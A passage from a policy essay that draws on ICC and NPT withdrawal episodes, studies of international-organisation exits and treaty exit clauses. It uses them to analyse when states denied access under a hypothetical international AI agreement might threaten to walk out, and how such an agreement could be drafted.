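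African presidents cared most about their own immunity. In 2009 the court issued an arrest warrant for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, and the African Union (AU) told its members not to carry it out. In March 2013 Kenya elected Uhuru Kenyatta as president and William Ruto as his deputy while both faced charges over the violence after an earlier election. Kenya's parliament voted that September to leave the court, and there was talk of a joint withdrawal before AU leaders met in October.

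The African Union's leaders declared that no serving head of state should face an international court, but they did not call for a collective withdrawal from the International Criminal Court. They asked the Security Council to postpone the Kenyan cases for a year. Seven members voted for the postponement and eight abstained, leaving it two votes short of the nine it needed.

Less than two weeks later, the court's members changed the rules on attending trial. Judges could now let an accused person take part by video, or excuse someone with "extraordinary public duties at the highest national level" and let lawyers appear instead. The new rules applied only to people who had answered a summons, as the Kenyans had, so they did not help Bashir, who was the subject of an arrest warrant.

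This was a real concession, and Ruto used it to miss most of his trial. The threat of a walkout probably helped secure it, though gunmen had also just attacked a shopping centre in Nairobi, which gave Kenya's leaders another reason to stay at home. The concession fell well short of immunity, and it somewhat resembled a side deal because it mainly benefited the member with the most urgent grievance. The prosecutor dropped the case against Kenyatta in December 2014, blaming obstruction and interference with witnesses. Judges ended Ruto's case in 2016, and Kenya remained a member of the court.

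### The withdrawal strategy of 2017

Three other governments announced in October 2016 that they were leaving, each for its own reasons. Burundi faced a preliminary inquiry into killings by its security forces. South Africa had let Bashir leave the country in 2015 despite the warrant, and said its duty to arrest him interfered with its work as a peacemaker. The Gambia's president, Yahya Jammeh, accused the court of persecuting Africans.

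At a summit in January 2017, the AU adopted what it called a withdrawal strategy. The document was not binding and set no date for leaving the court. Much of it dealt with reforms that might make leaving unnecessary, such as changing the court's treaty, hiring more Africans and strengthening African courts. The AU called for more research on collective withdrawal, which it said international law did not yet recognise.

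Some members did not fully support even this. Nigeria, Senegal and Cape Verde entered formal reservations, and Liberia objected to the paragraph adopting the strategy. Malawi, Tanzania, Tunisia and Zambia asked for more time to study the strategy. About twenty of the AU's members did not belong to the court, so they could support withdrawal without giving anything up.

The threat had largely collapsed by March. Jammeh had lost an election, and his successor, Adama Barrow, revoked the Gambia's notice in February. That month a South African court ruled that the government could not give notice without parliament's approval, and the government withdrew its notice.

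| State | Gave notice | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Burundi | October 2016 | Left in October 2017 |
| South Africa | October 2016 | Revoked its notice in March 2017 |
| The Gambia | November 2016 | Revoked its notice in February 2017 |
| Niger | 18 June 2026 | Due to leave in June 2027 |
| Burkina Faso and Mali | 24 June 2026 | Due to leave in June 2027 |

Judges approved a full investigation of Burundi two days before its withdrawal from the court took effect, and the court can still try crimes committed while the country was a member. The Philippines left in 2019, but its former president, Rodrigo Duterte, was in the court's custody in 2025. In 2019 the court's appeal judges also rejected the immunity the AU had demanded, ruling that Jordan should have arrested Bashir when he visited.

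The African campaign may have indirectly encouraged the court to investigate conflicts outside Africa. The prosecutor opened the first such investigation in Georgia in January 2016, and others followed in Asia, Latin America and Ukraine. Criticism from Africa gave the court a strong reason to look elsewhere, but the court would have had grounds to investigate many of these conflicts anyway, so the threat to leave explains only part of the change.

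### Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger

Military governments in Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger revived the idea in September 2025, when they jointly announced that they were leaving the court. They called it "a tool of neocolonial repression" (The Straits Times, *ICC confirms Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger move to leave court*, 2026) and accused it of disproportionately targeting African countries (allAfrica, *Somalia*, 2026).

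The three countries took nine months to file formal notices, which start a one-year waiting period. Human Rights Watch, a campaign group that supports the court, describes the notices in allAfrica's *West Africa* (2026). Niger complained that others had misused the court, and Burkina Faso called it selective and political. It is unclear from either complaint what particular concession would persuade them to stay. The officials who preside over the court's assembly of members expressed regret and offered talks. All three countries can still revoke their notices before June 2027, as the Gambia and, more recently, Hungary have done.

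The three states have held together better than the larger group did in 2016. They are allies with similar governments, and they had already left the West African regional bloc together in January 2025. Their armies also face accusations of mass killings, so they may want less scrutiny. Leaving is an odd choice for Mali, because the court's two convictions there were of Islamist militants, and Mali's army is still fighting their allies.

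### Why the results differed

| | Ozone treaty, 1989–1992 | ICC, 2013–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Money and technology to replace CFCs | Immunity for serving leaders and less focus on Africa |
| Members | China and India, with other developing countries | 34 African members of the court, divided over leaving |
| Outside option | More CFC production, but with trade bans | Fewer duties to the court, but no escape from past crimes |
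| Loss to the other side | Much of the benefit of giving up CFCs | Some cooperation and prestige |
| Side deals | None that split China and India | Attendance rules that mostly helped Kenya |
| Result | A $240 million fund and a new Article 5 | One change of rules and one departure |

China's and India's emissions would have harmed people in the countries that were refusing to pay into the ozone fund. When Burundi left the court, the people most likely to suffer were Burundian victims of later crimes. The European and Japanese governments that pay much of the court's budget regretted the departure, but it did them little harm.

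A walkout by all 34 African members would have been far more serious, because the court would have lost over a quarter of its members and most of the places where it was working. But its supporters had good reason to think this unlikely, since several African governments were openly defending the court and others did not want to lose it. In the terms used earlier, L was large for the whole group but p was close to zero, and L was small for the three states that did give notice.

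The ozone demand was also easier for the other side to meet. Rich countries could pay for new factories without weakening the ozone treaty, and some of their chemical companies expected to profit from selling the substitutes. Immunity for serving presidents, however, would have defeated much of the court's purpose. A request for supervised access to an AI model is closer to the ozone demand if the incumbents can supply it safely, but they may see a request for the model's weights as more like the demand for immunity.

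## Whether walkouts or delay do more damage

States denied access to AI could ruin an AI agreement by walking out, but the agreement could also decay while they stayed in and waited. A government deciding whether to join a walkout has to judge which danger is greater. The fullest argument for walking out concerns the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons have waited for disarmament since 1970.

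### The case for leaving the NPT together

In *Is it time to ditch the NPT?* (2019), the political scientists Pretorius and Sauer proposed that states serious about disarmament should consider leaving the treaty. They developed the argument in *Survival* in 2021 and in a longer study in 2022. Pretorius (2017) had been more hopeful, arguing that a treaty banning nuclear weapons would help the NPT survive, though she already warned that the nuclear powers' failure to disarm could eventually drive members out.

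The 2022 study starts from the political theorist David Beetham's account of legitimacy. In his view, an institution has legitimate power if it follows its own rules, its members share beliefs that justify those rules, and they show their consent through their actions. Pretorius and Sauer think the NPT now fails all three conditions. The nuclear powers have not disarmed, the members disagree about what the disarmament article promised, and many of them have shown their discontent by writing a separate treaty. On this account, membership counts as consent, which a state can withdraw by leaving. A state that stays therefore helps the nuclear powers present their weapons as lawful.

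A state that leaves the NPT on its own is likely to remind everyone of North Korea. But if a large group with clean inspection records left together and cited the nuclear powers' unkept promise to disarm, Pretorius and Sauer expect the stigma to fall on those powers. Leaving would also become easier for others, since the group would still reject nuclear weapons. They compare such a walkout to civil disobedience, in which people openly break a rule to defend the principle behind it. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (the ban treaty) could then replace the NPT.

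The proposal is for states not allied with a nuclear power. Pretorius and Sauer would also accept these states staying in the NPT if its members turned it into a forum with a timetable for making nuclear weapons illegal for everyone.

Their 2019 article was too optimistic in claiming that states leaving the NPT would lose "nothing". They later wrote that the United States had pushed for penalties including a cutoff of nuclear supplies, the return of earlier purchases and Security Council sanctions. In 2022 they acknowledged that states would not leave lightly and that few governments supported withdrawal.

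### Lost leverage and the risk of more bombs

Sergio Duarte, a former UN disarmament chief, replied in November 2019 with an article called *Ditch the Bomb, not the NPT*. He was then president of the Pugwash movement, which campaigns against nuclear weapons and shared his article (Pugwash 2019). Pretorius and Sauer are also active in Pugwash, so this was partly an argument among people who all oppose nuclear weapons.

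Duarte's main objection is that states leaving the NPT would give up their only legal hold over the nuclear powers. In a second article that week, *Anxiety Looms Over the 10th NPT Review Conference Next Year*, Duarte (2019) pointed out that no other treaty legally binds those powers to work towards disarmament. He found the proposals to leave "disturbing", but he accepted that the NPT had not kept its promises and that members would question it more the longer this went on. He also thought that states without nuclear weapons might have been wiser in 1995 to keep the power to renew the treaty every 25 years. Harries (2021), in *Response*, called it reckless to demolish one of the few remaining foundations of arms control, even a flawed one.

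Pretorius and Sauer reply that members must weigh this legal claim against the legitimacy their membership gives the nuclear powers' weapons. The reply has some force because the disarmament article is so vague that nobody has managed to enforce it. It would be weaker in a dispute over AI if the agreement promised a particular model by a particular date, because an excluded state that walked out would give up a claim it had a fair chance of winning.

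Duarte also worried that a collapse of the NPT would let nuclear weapons spread. Pretorius and Sauer expect most states that leave to stay non-nuclear, because they already belong to the ban treaty or would join it, and many are also in regional nuclear-weapon-free zones. They say that governments could attach their inspection agreements to the ban treaty instead. But the standard inspection agreement lasts only as long as a state belongs to the NPT, so every state that left would have to amend or replace its agreement with the IAEA, and a government with something to hide could delay doing so.

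If some states did build weapons after leaving the NPT, Pretorius and Sauer would blame the treaty's lost legitimacy rather than the walkout. This seems hard to test, because a state might want a bomb out of resentment toward the nuclear powers and still find one easier to build once the inspectors had gone.

Pretorius and Sauer argue that a walkout would be safe because the leavers would keep obeying the same limits, but that would also leave the nuclear powers with little to fear except embarrassment. States denied access under an AI agreement would face the same trade-off between safety and leverage. If they promised to keep every safety duty after leaving, incumbents would lose little by letting them go, but without any such promise the threat would work by putting everyone in danger, including the states that left.

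### The ban treaty as protest without exit

The ban treaty shows what discontented states can do without leaving the NPT. It forbids its members from developing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, with no exception for the five recognised nuclear powers. States without nuclear weapons negotiated it at the UN in 2017 after years of deadlock elsewhere, and it came into force in January 2021. Its supporters stayed in the NPT and describe the two treaties as compatible. Pretorius and Sauer call this "exit without exiting", because these states rejected the nuclear powers' control over disarmament talks while keeping their own NPT obligations.

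By September 2026 the nuclear weapons ban treaty had 75 parties, and another 25 states had signed but not ratified it, according to Kawasaki (2026), in *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます*. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) reported that the total had reached 101 when the treaty's first review conference met in New York. All nine nuclear-armed states have stayed out, along with the NATO countries, Japan, South Korea and Australia, which rely on American nuclear protection.

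The conference opened on 30 November with an appeal from Guterres for more ratifications (allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026)). Unlike the last three NPT conferences, it ended with an agreed statement, on 4 December (Nippon.com's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026)). The nuclear powers' absence made agreement easier but limited what the members could achieve. They agreed to help communities harmed by nuclear tests but postponed setting up a trust fund to pay for it (Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026)).

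The United States seems to have taken the protest seriously. It called the ban treaty "dangerous" for the NPT and asked states to withdraw their ratifications, according to the Toda Peace Institute's *Sovereignty as Responsibility and the Ban Treaty*. But there is little sign that the ban has led to disarmament. Its obligations do not bind states that have not signed, although The Strategist's *The path from nuclear prohibition to disarmament* argues that a treaty negotiated through the UN must affect how legitimate nuclear weapons seem. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026.

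A second treaty can also undermine the first. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists warned of "forum-shopping", in which a state that has broken the NPT's inspection rules cites its membership of the ban treaty to soften criticism. It proposed automatically suspending a state's standing in the ban treaty if the IAEA found the state in breach.

Excluded states could respond similarly to withheld AI access by writing an agreement that puts the same limits on every country and joining it while staying in the two-tier regime. This would do little harm to safety and would not by itself speed up delivery of a model. But it could make a later exit threat more believable, because the states would already belong to another agreement and could leave without appearing to want to build something dangerous.

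### Whether one exit leads to others

Much of the fear of walkouts is that each withdrawal will make the next more likely. In statistical work from 2019 covering 493 organisations since 1945, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas linked withdrawals to contagion. But in their 2026 brief, they say that one state's exit does not usually prompt others, which seems at first to contradict the earlier finding.

The two findings are compatible because withdrawals are so rare. Suppose an organisation has 100 members, each with a 0.1% chance of leaving in an ordinary year. If a prominent member leaves and the chance for each of the others triples to 0.3%, the chance that at least one of them leaves within a year rises from about 9% to about 26%. A researcher with enough data would find this large effect, yet in about three out of four cases no other member would leave that year.

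The brief also says that exits are more likely to spread when the departing state is economically or politically powerful, as happened at the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO). Britain withdrew in 2012, and eight more countries had followed by 2017. One of them was Denmark, which had promised the organisation extra money when the United States left in the 1990s.

States that share a grievance can also leave at around the same time without copying one another. The brief gives the whaling commission's moratorium as an example. Withheld access would be such a grievance, so the low average rate of contagion probably understates the risk to an AI agreement. A state that saw another leave over an overdue model would also learn something about its own chances of receiving one.

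What happens to the first state to leave can also affect whether others follow. Britain's difficult departure from the European Union made voters in other member states more favourable to staying. Incumbents in an AI agreement might therefore try to make the first exit painful, especially if they feared thirty more. They could discourage further exits more easily by delivering the model to those who stayed.

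### Why North Korea had no followers

Nuclear strategists often argue that when one state acquires nuclear weapons, others follow. Ford, a former official on the US National Security Council staff, writes that a state that leaves the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may upset the regional military balance, put pressure on its neighbours to acquire weapons, and pass technology to others. He adds that several governments, including Iran's, have threatened to leave since North Korea did.

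None of them has given notice of withdrawal. Japan and South Korea had the strongest reasons to respond to North Korea's bomb and the industry to build their own, and both remain in the treaty without nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons have also spread less widely than people once feared. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and today nine do.

Nuclear weapons have sometimes spread from one rival to the next, however. China tested a bomb in 1964, India followed with a test in 1974, and Pakistan built weapons to match India's. In other cases, the United States stepped in. Taiwan and South Korea both worked on nuclear weapons in the 1970s but stopped under American pressure, and the United States has remained committed to defending Japan and South Korea. American protection is therefore a good part of the reason no other country followed North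 Korea out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty after 2003, so their staying tells us less about what would happen if nobody intervened.

North Korea had also broken the rules before it left, so few governments wanted to imitate it. An excluded state that had complied with an AI agreement before leaving would set a more attractive example. Incumbents could reduce the pressure on its neighbours roughly as the United States did, by offering them protection, such as help defending their networks against AI-driven attacks. But states that had already waited years for one promise to be kept might not trust another.

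### Which departures kill an organisation

In their 2024 study, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas tested whether withdrawals make international organisations more likely to end. They followed 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014 and counted one as ended if it fell below three members, held no full meeting for ten years or closed its secretariat. Of these, 136 ended, an average of 0.7% a year. The researchers estimated how a withdrawal in one year changed the risk of an organisation ending in the next, allowing for factors such as its size, region and subject.

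| Who left | Estimated effect on the yearly risk of death | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Any member | 1.6 times as high | 0.4 to 6.4 times |
| A founding member | 5.3 times as high | 1.4 to 20 times |

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas conclude that withdrawals in general do not hasten an organisation's death, but that founders' withdrawals do. However, the range in the first row is so wide that the data cannot rule out a sizeable increase in risk from an ordinary departure. Most organisations easily survive losing one member, but the study is weaker evidence that ordinary departures are safe than its main result may suggest.

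It is also unclear how much of the harm that follows founders' departures is caused by those departures. The United States and Brazil, two founders of the International Tin Council, did not sign its new agreement in 1982, and the council ended in 1990. But demand for tin had been falling and producers outside the council were selling too much, so the departures may have been a symptom of its decline. Excluded states that signed an AI agreement at the start would count as founders. If they left because the central bargain had failed, their exit would probably be both a symptom and a cause of the agreement's decline.

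An organisation can lose an economically powerful member with little damage. Of the 51 organisations that lost one, only five later ceased to exist. Some powerful states came back, and in other cases the remaining members reformed the organisation without them. UNIDO lost a quarter of its budget when the United States left, but it cut staff and kept operating.

The study provides little evidence about what would happen if thirty states left at once. No organisation in the data lost more than five members in a single year, and departures by more than 30% of the membership were rare. In the largest, 63% of the members of a Central European free-trade group left in 2004, but they did so to join the European Union rather than in protest, and new members soon replaced them.

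Survival is also a poor measure of whether a safety agreement works. The League of Nations had 58 members at its peak and still had 23 when it formally closed in April 1946, years after it had failed to prevent the Second World War. An AI agreement could keep its secretariat and annual meetings long after it had ceased to prevent anyone from building dangerous systems.

### What happens to the states that leave

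A walkout may damage cooperation even if the agreement survives. In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt measured this with UN records of 2,579 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010. On 572 occasions, a state left one of these treaties while the other members remained bound. Schmidt used only the first exit from each treaty, 222 in all, because one departure makes others more likely and governments may expect the later ones.

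For each exit, Schmidt compared how often members and non-members of the abandoned treaty ratified agreements with the departing state before and after it left. Members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with that state over the following seven years, with no similar drop among non-members. Since both groups knew about the withdrawal, Schmidt thinks the members reacted to a broken relationship and not simply to news that the departing state was unreliable.

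Leaving a treaty had a modest effect, with about eight agreements lost out of every hundred. The effect was larger after prominent exits, and it spread to other subjects only when the abandoned treaty dealt with security or economics. An AI agreement would deal with both. Leaving would also damage relations with the incumbents, whose chips and cloud services the leavers would still need.

Schmidt left out coordinated exits such as the end of the Warsaw Pact, so the 7.9% may not apply to a joint walkout. States that left together would presumably stay on good terms with each other, but they might anger the incumbents more than one small departure would.

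Other costs seem bearable for most leavers. In *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025) found that leavers had a lower chance of winning a temporary seat on the Security Council, but that states leaving economic organisations suffered only limited material losses on average. They expected this partly because states choose when to leave, and those that would lose most tend to stay. Many states excluded from AI access could be among those that would lose most.

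### How delay does its damage

Delay harms a treaty more gradually than a walkout does, so the harm is harder to measure. Pretorius and Sauer blame both the unkept disarmament promises and the example set by the nuclear powers, which they think encourages other states to want the bomb. India complained of "nuclear apartheid" for decades, but it also worried about China and Pakistan, so it is hard to know how much the unfairness mattered.

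Experts have long warned that the treaty is in trouble. *A World Without the NPT Redux* (2020), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), described serious challenges to its effectiveness and perhaps to its survival. In *Taking a sledgehammer to the nuclear nonproliferation regime*, von Hippel and Mousavian (2026) described the treaty as "fraying". But they were writing during the crisis over Iran, and attacks on a member's nuclear sites are a different problem from slow disarmament.

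Pretorius and Sauer themselves cite three studies that disagree that the NPT is falling apart, including one from 2014 in which Liviu Horovitz argued that the treaty will not collapse. Its members' behaviour partly supports him. They complain at every conference, and a hundred have joined or signed the ban treaty, but only North Korea has left the NPT.

They have been less willing to accept new obligations. Since 1997 the IAEA has offered states an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, and Brazil has declined to sign it. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy ruled out further restrictions until the nuclear powers had made progress on disarmament. Brazil's refusal broke no treaty, but it left inspectors with fewer rights in a country that enriches uranium.

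The same kind of refusal could do more harm to an AI agreement, because its rules would need frequent updating. Suppose the agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and better methods each year halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability. After three years, a developer within the limit could build a model that would have taken 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. Incumbents would need the other members' consent to lower the limit. Governments still waiting for access to the incumbents' models could refuse, and the agreement would weaken every year without anyone leaving it.

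The NPT's survival offers only limited reassurance that delay does little damage. The treaty has lasted 56 years, but the chance of lasting that long is about a third for a treaty with a 2% risk of collapse each year, and about 6% for one with a 5% yearly risk. One surviving treaty cannot show which risk is closer to the truth.

### A rough comparison of the risks

Simple arithmetic can show what a government would have to believe to prefer an exit threat to waiting. Suppose, for illustration, that continued delay gives an AI agreement a 2% chance of collapsing each year. The chance that it collapses within ten years is then 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

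Now suppose that the excluded states make a joint threat instead. It succeeds with probability x, in which case access arrives and the danger passes. It fails with probability 1 − x, and the agreement then collapses 40% of the time. The threat does less damage than delay if:

0.4 × (1 − x) < 0.18

This is true if x is more than about 54%. The next table shows how much the result depends on the assumptions. Its lowest yearly risk, 0.7%, is the average death rate that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found among international organisations.

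| Yearly risk from delay | Risk over ten years | Success needed if 20% of failed threats bring collapse | Success needed if 40% do | Success needed if 80% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 7% | 66% | 83% | 92% |
| 2% | 18% | 9% | 54% | 77% |
| 5% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

In the cells with 0%, delay is so dangerous that a threat does no more damage than waiting, even if it always fails. With a yearly risk of 0.7%, the states would need to be very confident that the threat would work. Two governments could agree that the complaint is just and still disagree about a walkout because one thinks the agreement is sturdier than the other does.

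The basic calculation makes threats look slightly better than they are. If a threat fails and the agreement survives, the delay presumably continues, along with its 18% risk. Counting that risk raises the success rate needed in the main example from 54% to about 64%. Access can also bring dangers, such as the theft of a model from one of the new sites. If a successful threat added a 5% risk of disaster for that reason, the success rate needed would rise from the original 54% to about 62%.

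States often abandon threats to leave, which makes a refused threat less likely to end the agreement. If they carried out only one refused threat in seven, and half of those walkouts ended the agreement, a refused threat would cause immediate collapse only about 7% of the time. Even if the delay continued after a refusal, the threat would need to succeed only about 24% of the time to do less damage than waiting. But incumbents who knew that the states would probably back down would have little reason to give in, so threats might not succeed even that often.

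No study gives a reliable value for x, and it would differ from group to group. It would probably be well below 54% for a small group that incumbents could buy off, or for one whose members had little to threaten with. It might exceed 54% for a large group that included several states with big data centres.

### If one defector is enough

The disaster considered so far is the collapse of the whole agreement. But for some kinds of AI, a single state that built a forbidden system might cause a catastrophe. In that case, a walkout would be dangerous even if most members stayed.

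If every failed threat leads to a walkout and five of the leavers start forbidden projects, at least one project would succeed about 23% of the time at the 95% interception rate used earlier. Combined with the 40% chance of collapse, this means a failed threat would bring disaster about 54% of the time. The threat would then need to succeed at least 66% of the time to do less damage than delay.

But waiting states can defect too, and a frustrated government may be more tempted to cheat. Suppose 30 states are waiting, each with a 1% chance of starting a secret project in any year, and inspectors catch 98% of projects. Over ten years, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 6%. This raises the total risk from delay from 18% to 23% and brings the success rate a threat needs back down to about 57%.

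Whether walkouts or delay do more damage depends mostly on how well inspections work while states remain members. If inspectors catch nearly every violator, delay is much safer than a walkout, because the waiting states stay under inspection. If inspections are weak, a state that stays is not much safer than one that leaves. Incumbents who want excluded states to wait therefore have a strong reason to invest in inspections, and the excluded states have a reason to ask for something in return for admitting inspectors.

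### If AI advances in months

Ten years is a long time in AI, and if systems capable of causing a catastrophe could arrive within two, the agreement would most need to hold for those two years. At a 2% yearly risk, delay would bring only a 4% chance of collapse in that time, while a failed threat could still bring a 40% chance. For a threat to be no riskier than delay, the excluded states would need a success rate of about 90%, which hardly any group could count on.

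Fast progress would also make states lose patience with delay sooner. If the risk of collapse were 2% every three months, delay would carry a 15% risk over the two years, and the success rate walkouts need would fall to about 63%. Fast progress therefore counts against walkouts only if the agreement can keep its members' trust during the dangerous period.

Walking out of an AI agreement would leave less time to repair a mistake. A country that rejoins the International Whaling Commission after three years can usually pick up where it left off, but a state that spent three years outside an AI agreement might have published a training method or released a model that anyone could copy. Rejoining would not undo that.

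## Exit clauses that punish delay and keep the safety duties

A threat to withdraw works because the states that leave would drop their safety duties, which also makes it dangerous. A treaty could reduce the danger by giving excluded states something else to withhold when access is late. Most of these states contribute little to an AI agreement besides their own restraint, so the drafters would have to create other duties that incumbents value but safety does not depend on.

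| Duty a state might drop | What incumbents would lose | Danger to others |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to the agreement's budget | Money | Fewer inspections, unless a late incumbent has to cover the gap |
| Trade preferences for incumbents' AI companies | Sales | Very little |
| Recognition of incumbents' right to run frontier systems | Political support | Very little |
| Cluster limits, inspections and chip records | Security | High |

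Five kinds of clause could use the first three rows and leave the last one unchanged. They differ in how many states must act and in how easily either side could abuse them.

### Suspending duties when access is late

The simplest clause works like a late-delivery penalty in a building contract. The treaty sets a date for access, and if a neutral body confirms that an incumbent has missed it, each state still waiting may suspend the listed duties until it receives the model. States remain in the treaty, and each can act without waiting for the others. A state can also penalise only the late incumbent, which it could not do by suspending a limit on data centres.

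World trade law works roughly like this. In 2007, World Trade Organization arbitrators found that Antigua and Barbuda could suspend up to $21 million a year of its duties to protect American intellectual property, because the United States had kept out its online gambling companies. Antigua was still seeking a settlement many years later. A country can have a good case and the right to retaliate but be too small for its retaliation to hurt.

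Arms control shows why it matters which duties an exit clause lists. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1990) records that Belgium suspended that treaty in November 2023 and Belarus did so in 2024. Neither formally withdrew, but the treaty consists mainly of limits on tanks, artillery and aircraft, so suspending it meant suspending the safety duties.

Incumbents would try to avoid the penalty by delivering something that barely counted as access. Excluded states short of money would be tempted to find fault with a good model so they could stop paying for it. Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol avoids the second problem because it excuses a country that has not received help but does not let that country charge the donors. For the same reason, it puts less pressure on the donors.

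### A fixed term with a renewal vote

A treaty could instead expire on a set date unless its members vote to renew it, with excluded states holding enough votes to block renewal. In 1995, the states that opposed making the NPT permanent could vote on its extension but had too few votes to block a permanent one on their own.

The cost of buying a renewal depends on the voting rule. Suppose an agreement has 40 parties, of which ten are incumbents or allies that already have access. If renewal takes a majority of all the parties, the ten need votes from only 11 of the 30 excluded states. If it takes two-thirds of the excluded states voting separately, they need 20. At the earlier price of 6 for each side deal, the votes would cost 66 under the first rule and 120 under the second. Giving everyone access would cost 100, so keeping the promise is cheaper only under the second rule.

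Under the second rule, eleven states could block renewal together, but none could do it alone. Daßler and colleagues mention in a footnote that an advantage of large majorities is that they can give a group a veto without giving one to each member. If every state had a veto, a single government could threaten to block renewal to win concessions on something unrelated, such as its debts. Eleven governments could still try this, but they would first have to agree on what to ask for.

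The drafters also have to decide what ends if the vote fails. Finke proposes a five-year agreement during which a new organisation works out the conditions for safely relaxing the limits. If the parties cannot agree on those conditions, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. Ending it would be a poor threat for excluded states to make, because lifting the limits would help whoever had the largest data centres. They would do better if a failed vote ended only the incumbents' permission to run frontier systems and left everyone's safety duties in force.

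Finke also warns that developers who expect an agreement to lapse could spend its last months preparing to expand, and that a known end date lets lobbyists plan their campaigns around it. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, is not an encouraging precedent either. The two countries extended it in 2021, two days before it was due to run out, Russia later suspended its participation, and it has now expired.

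The Genocide Convention has a milder kind of fixed term. Under Article XIV, it first ran for ten years and now continues in five-year periods (United Nations, 2023). A party may leave at the end of a period with at least six months' notice. Nobody votes, so there is no blocking share, but every dissatisfied state faces the same deadline. In an AI agreement, a shared deadline would help a group whose members were each waiting for another to leave first, but it would also concentrate the departures on one day.

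### Notices that force a conference

A collective trigger would require a conference once a set number of states gave notice of withdrawal, and no notice would take effect until the conference ended. This would protect each state from having to leave alone and give incumbents a last chance to provide the withheld access.

Forcing a meeting has good precedents. The 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests obliges its three original members, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, to call an amendment conference if a third of the parties request one. According to Faille (1989), requests from Tanzania and Papua New Guinea took the total above a third in March 1989. Campaigners for the conference wanted to extend the ban to underground tests.

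They got their conference in January 1991, but it did not produce the ban. The United Nations' *Developments since the Fourth Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (1994) reports that 100 of the 117 parties came to New York and could not reach a decision on the substance. They voted 74 to 2, with 19 abstentions, to let the conference's president continue consultations. The United States and Britain voted against. Any amendment needed the consent of all three original members, so these two could block the ban without losing anything.

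A single notice of withdrawal can also force a meeting. The Treaty on Open Skies let members make unarmed surveillance flights over one another. *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Treaty on Open Skies* explains that a notice of withdrawal requires a conference within 30 to 60 days. The United States gave notice on 22 May 2020, and representatives of the 34 parties met by video on 6 July. The treaty gave them an opportunity to "share views" on the withdrawal's effects, according to the OSCE's *Conference of States Parties to the Open Skies Treaty discusses U.S. intent* (2020). The United States left that November.

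These conferences were weak because nothing happened if they failed. A little-known treaty on oil spills linked the meeting to a consequence. The 1971 Fund Convention made companies that received oil by sea pay into a fund for victims of tanker accidents. If a large contributor left, everyone else's bills would rise. Article 42, in the text reproduced by the Admiralty & Maritime Law Guide's *International Convention on the Establishment of an International Fund for Compensation* (1971), dealt with this in stages:

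1. A state gives notice, which takes effect after a year.
2. Within 90 days, any member that expects much higher contributions may ask for a special meeting, which must follow within 60 days.
3. If the meeting agrees about the contributions, any member may leave on the same date as the first state, provided that it gives notice at least 120 days before.

On the slowest schedule, the meeting would take place about 150 days after the first notice, and the deadline for joining the exit would fall on day 245. Governments would have about three months after the meeting to see how many others were leaving and decide whether to join them. The drafters made it easier for states to leave together because they thought it unfair to make the last few members stay and pay the bill. An AI agreement could use the same timetable but apply it only to payments and trade preferences.

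If three notices are enough to call a conference, governments could call them constantly as an easy form of harassment. If the number is high, incumbents can stop the conference by paying a few states to stay quiet. Even a third of members may be hard to reach. In 1999, when the oil fund was failing, its director still thought it unlikely that a third of its remaining members would request a conference to change the treaty, according to IOPC Funds' *Winding up of the 1971 Fund* (1999).

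### A minimum membership

Article XV of the Genocide Convention would end the convention if departures left it with fewer than sixteen parties. With a similar clause in an AI agreement, every departure would threaten the whole agreement, and L, the incumbents' loss, would include everything they valued in it. The Genocide Convention has more than 150 parties and has never come near its minimum, but a badly chosen minimum caused problems for the oil fund's members.

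The treaty behind the old oil-spill compensation fund was to lapse when membership fell below three. After a better fund opened in 1996, members moved to it, and the old fund shrank from 76 states in May 1998 to 45 by August 1999. It could no longer count on enough members attending to hold a valid meeting. Several governments feared that a tanker would spill oil in a remaining member's waters when no company was left to pay the victims. But the treaty was still in force, and the fund's director saw almost no chance of membership falling below three soon. He sent staff to members' capitals and, with a colleague, met diplomats from 21 of the remaining states in New York to explain why they should leave.

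The members eventually raised the minimum membership. IOPC Funds' *Winding up of the 1971 Fund* (2001) describes a protocol that would end the treaty once membership fell below 25. The treaty ceased to apply on 24 May 2002, when 24 states remained, according to the International Environmental Agreements Database. The fund still had to pay for earlier spills.

In an AI agreement, setting the minimum membership too low would leave a hollow treaty like this one. Setting it close to the current membership would also be dangerous. If the agreement lapsed below 45 parties and had exactly 45, any one of them could end it by leaving, and even the smallest could demand concessions for staying. An incumbent that wanted to escape its own limits could quietly encourage others to leave, as the fund's director did openly. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 went further, since one member's notice could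 end it for everybody. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits on battleships expired two years later.

An AI agreement could also set its minimum in computing power rather than number of states, so that incumbents could not keep it in force by recruiting countries with no chips. IOPC Funds' *Decisión nº* (2001) records a plan to end the oil treaty on a similar basis, because the remaining members' oil imports had fallen below 100 million tonnes. But a minimum based on computing power would give most of the leverage to a few rich excluded states, and the incumbents could pay those states.

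The clause is tolerable only if something safe replaces the provisions that lapse. The oil treaty's members already had a newer fund to join. An AI agreement could provide that if membership fell below the minimum, the incumbents' privileges would end and the limits on excluded states would apply to everyone. Incumbents would hate this, so it would be a real penalty, though they might ignore it.

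### Partial exit

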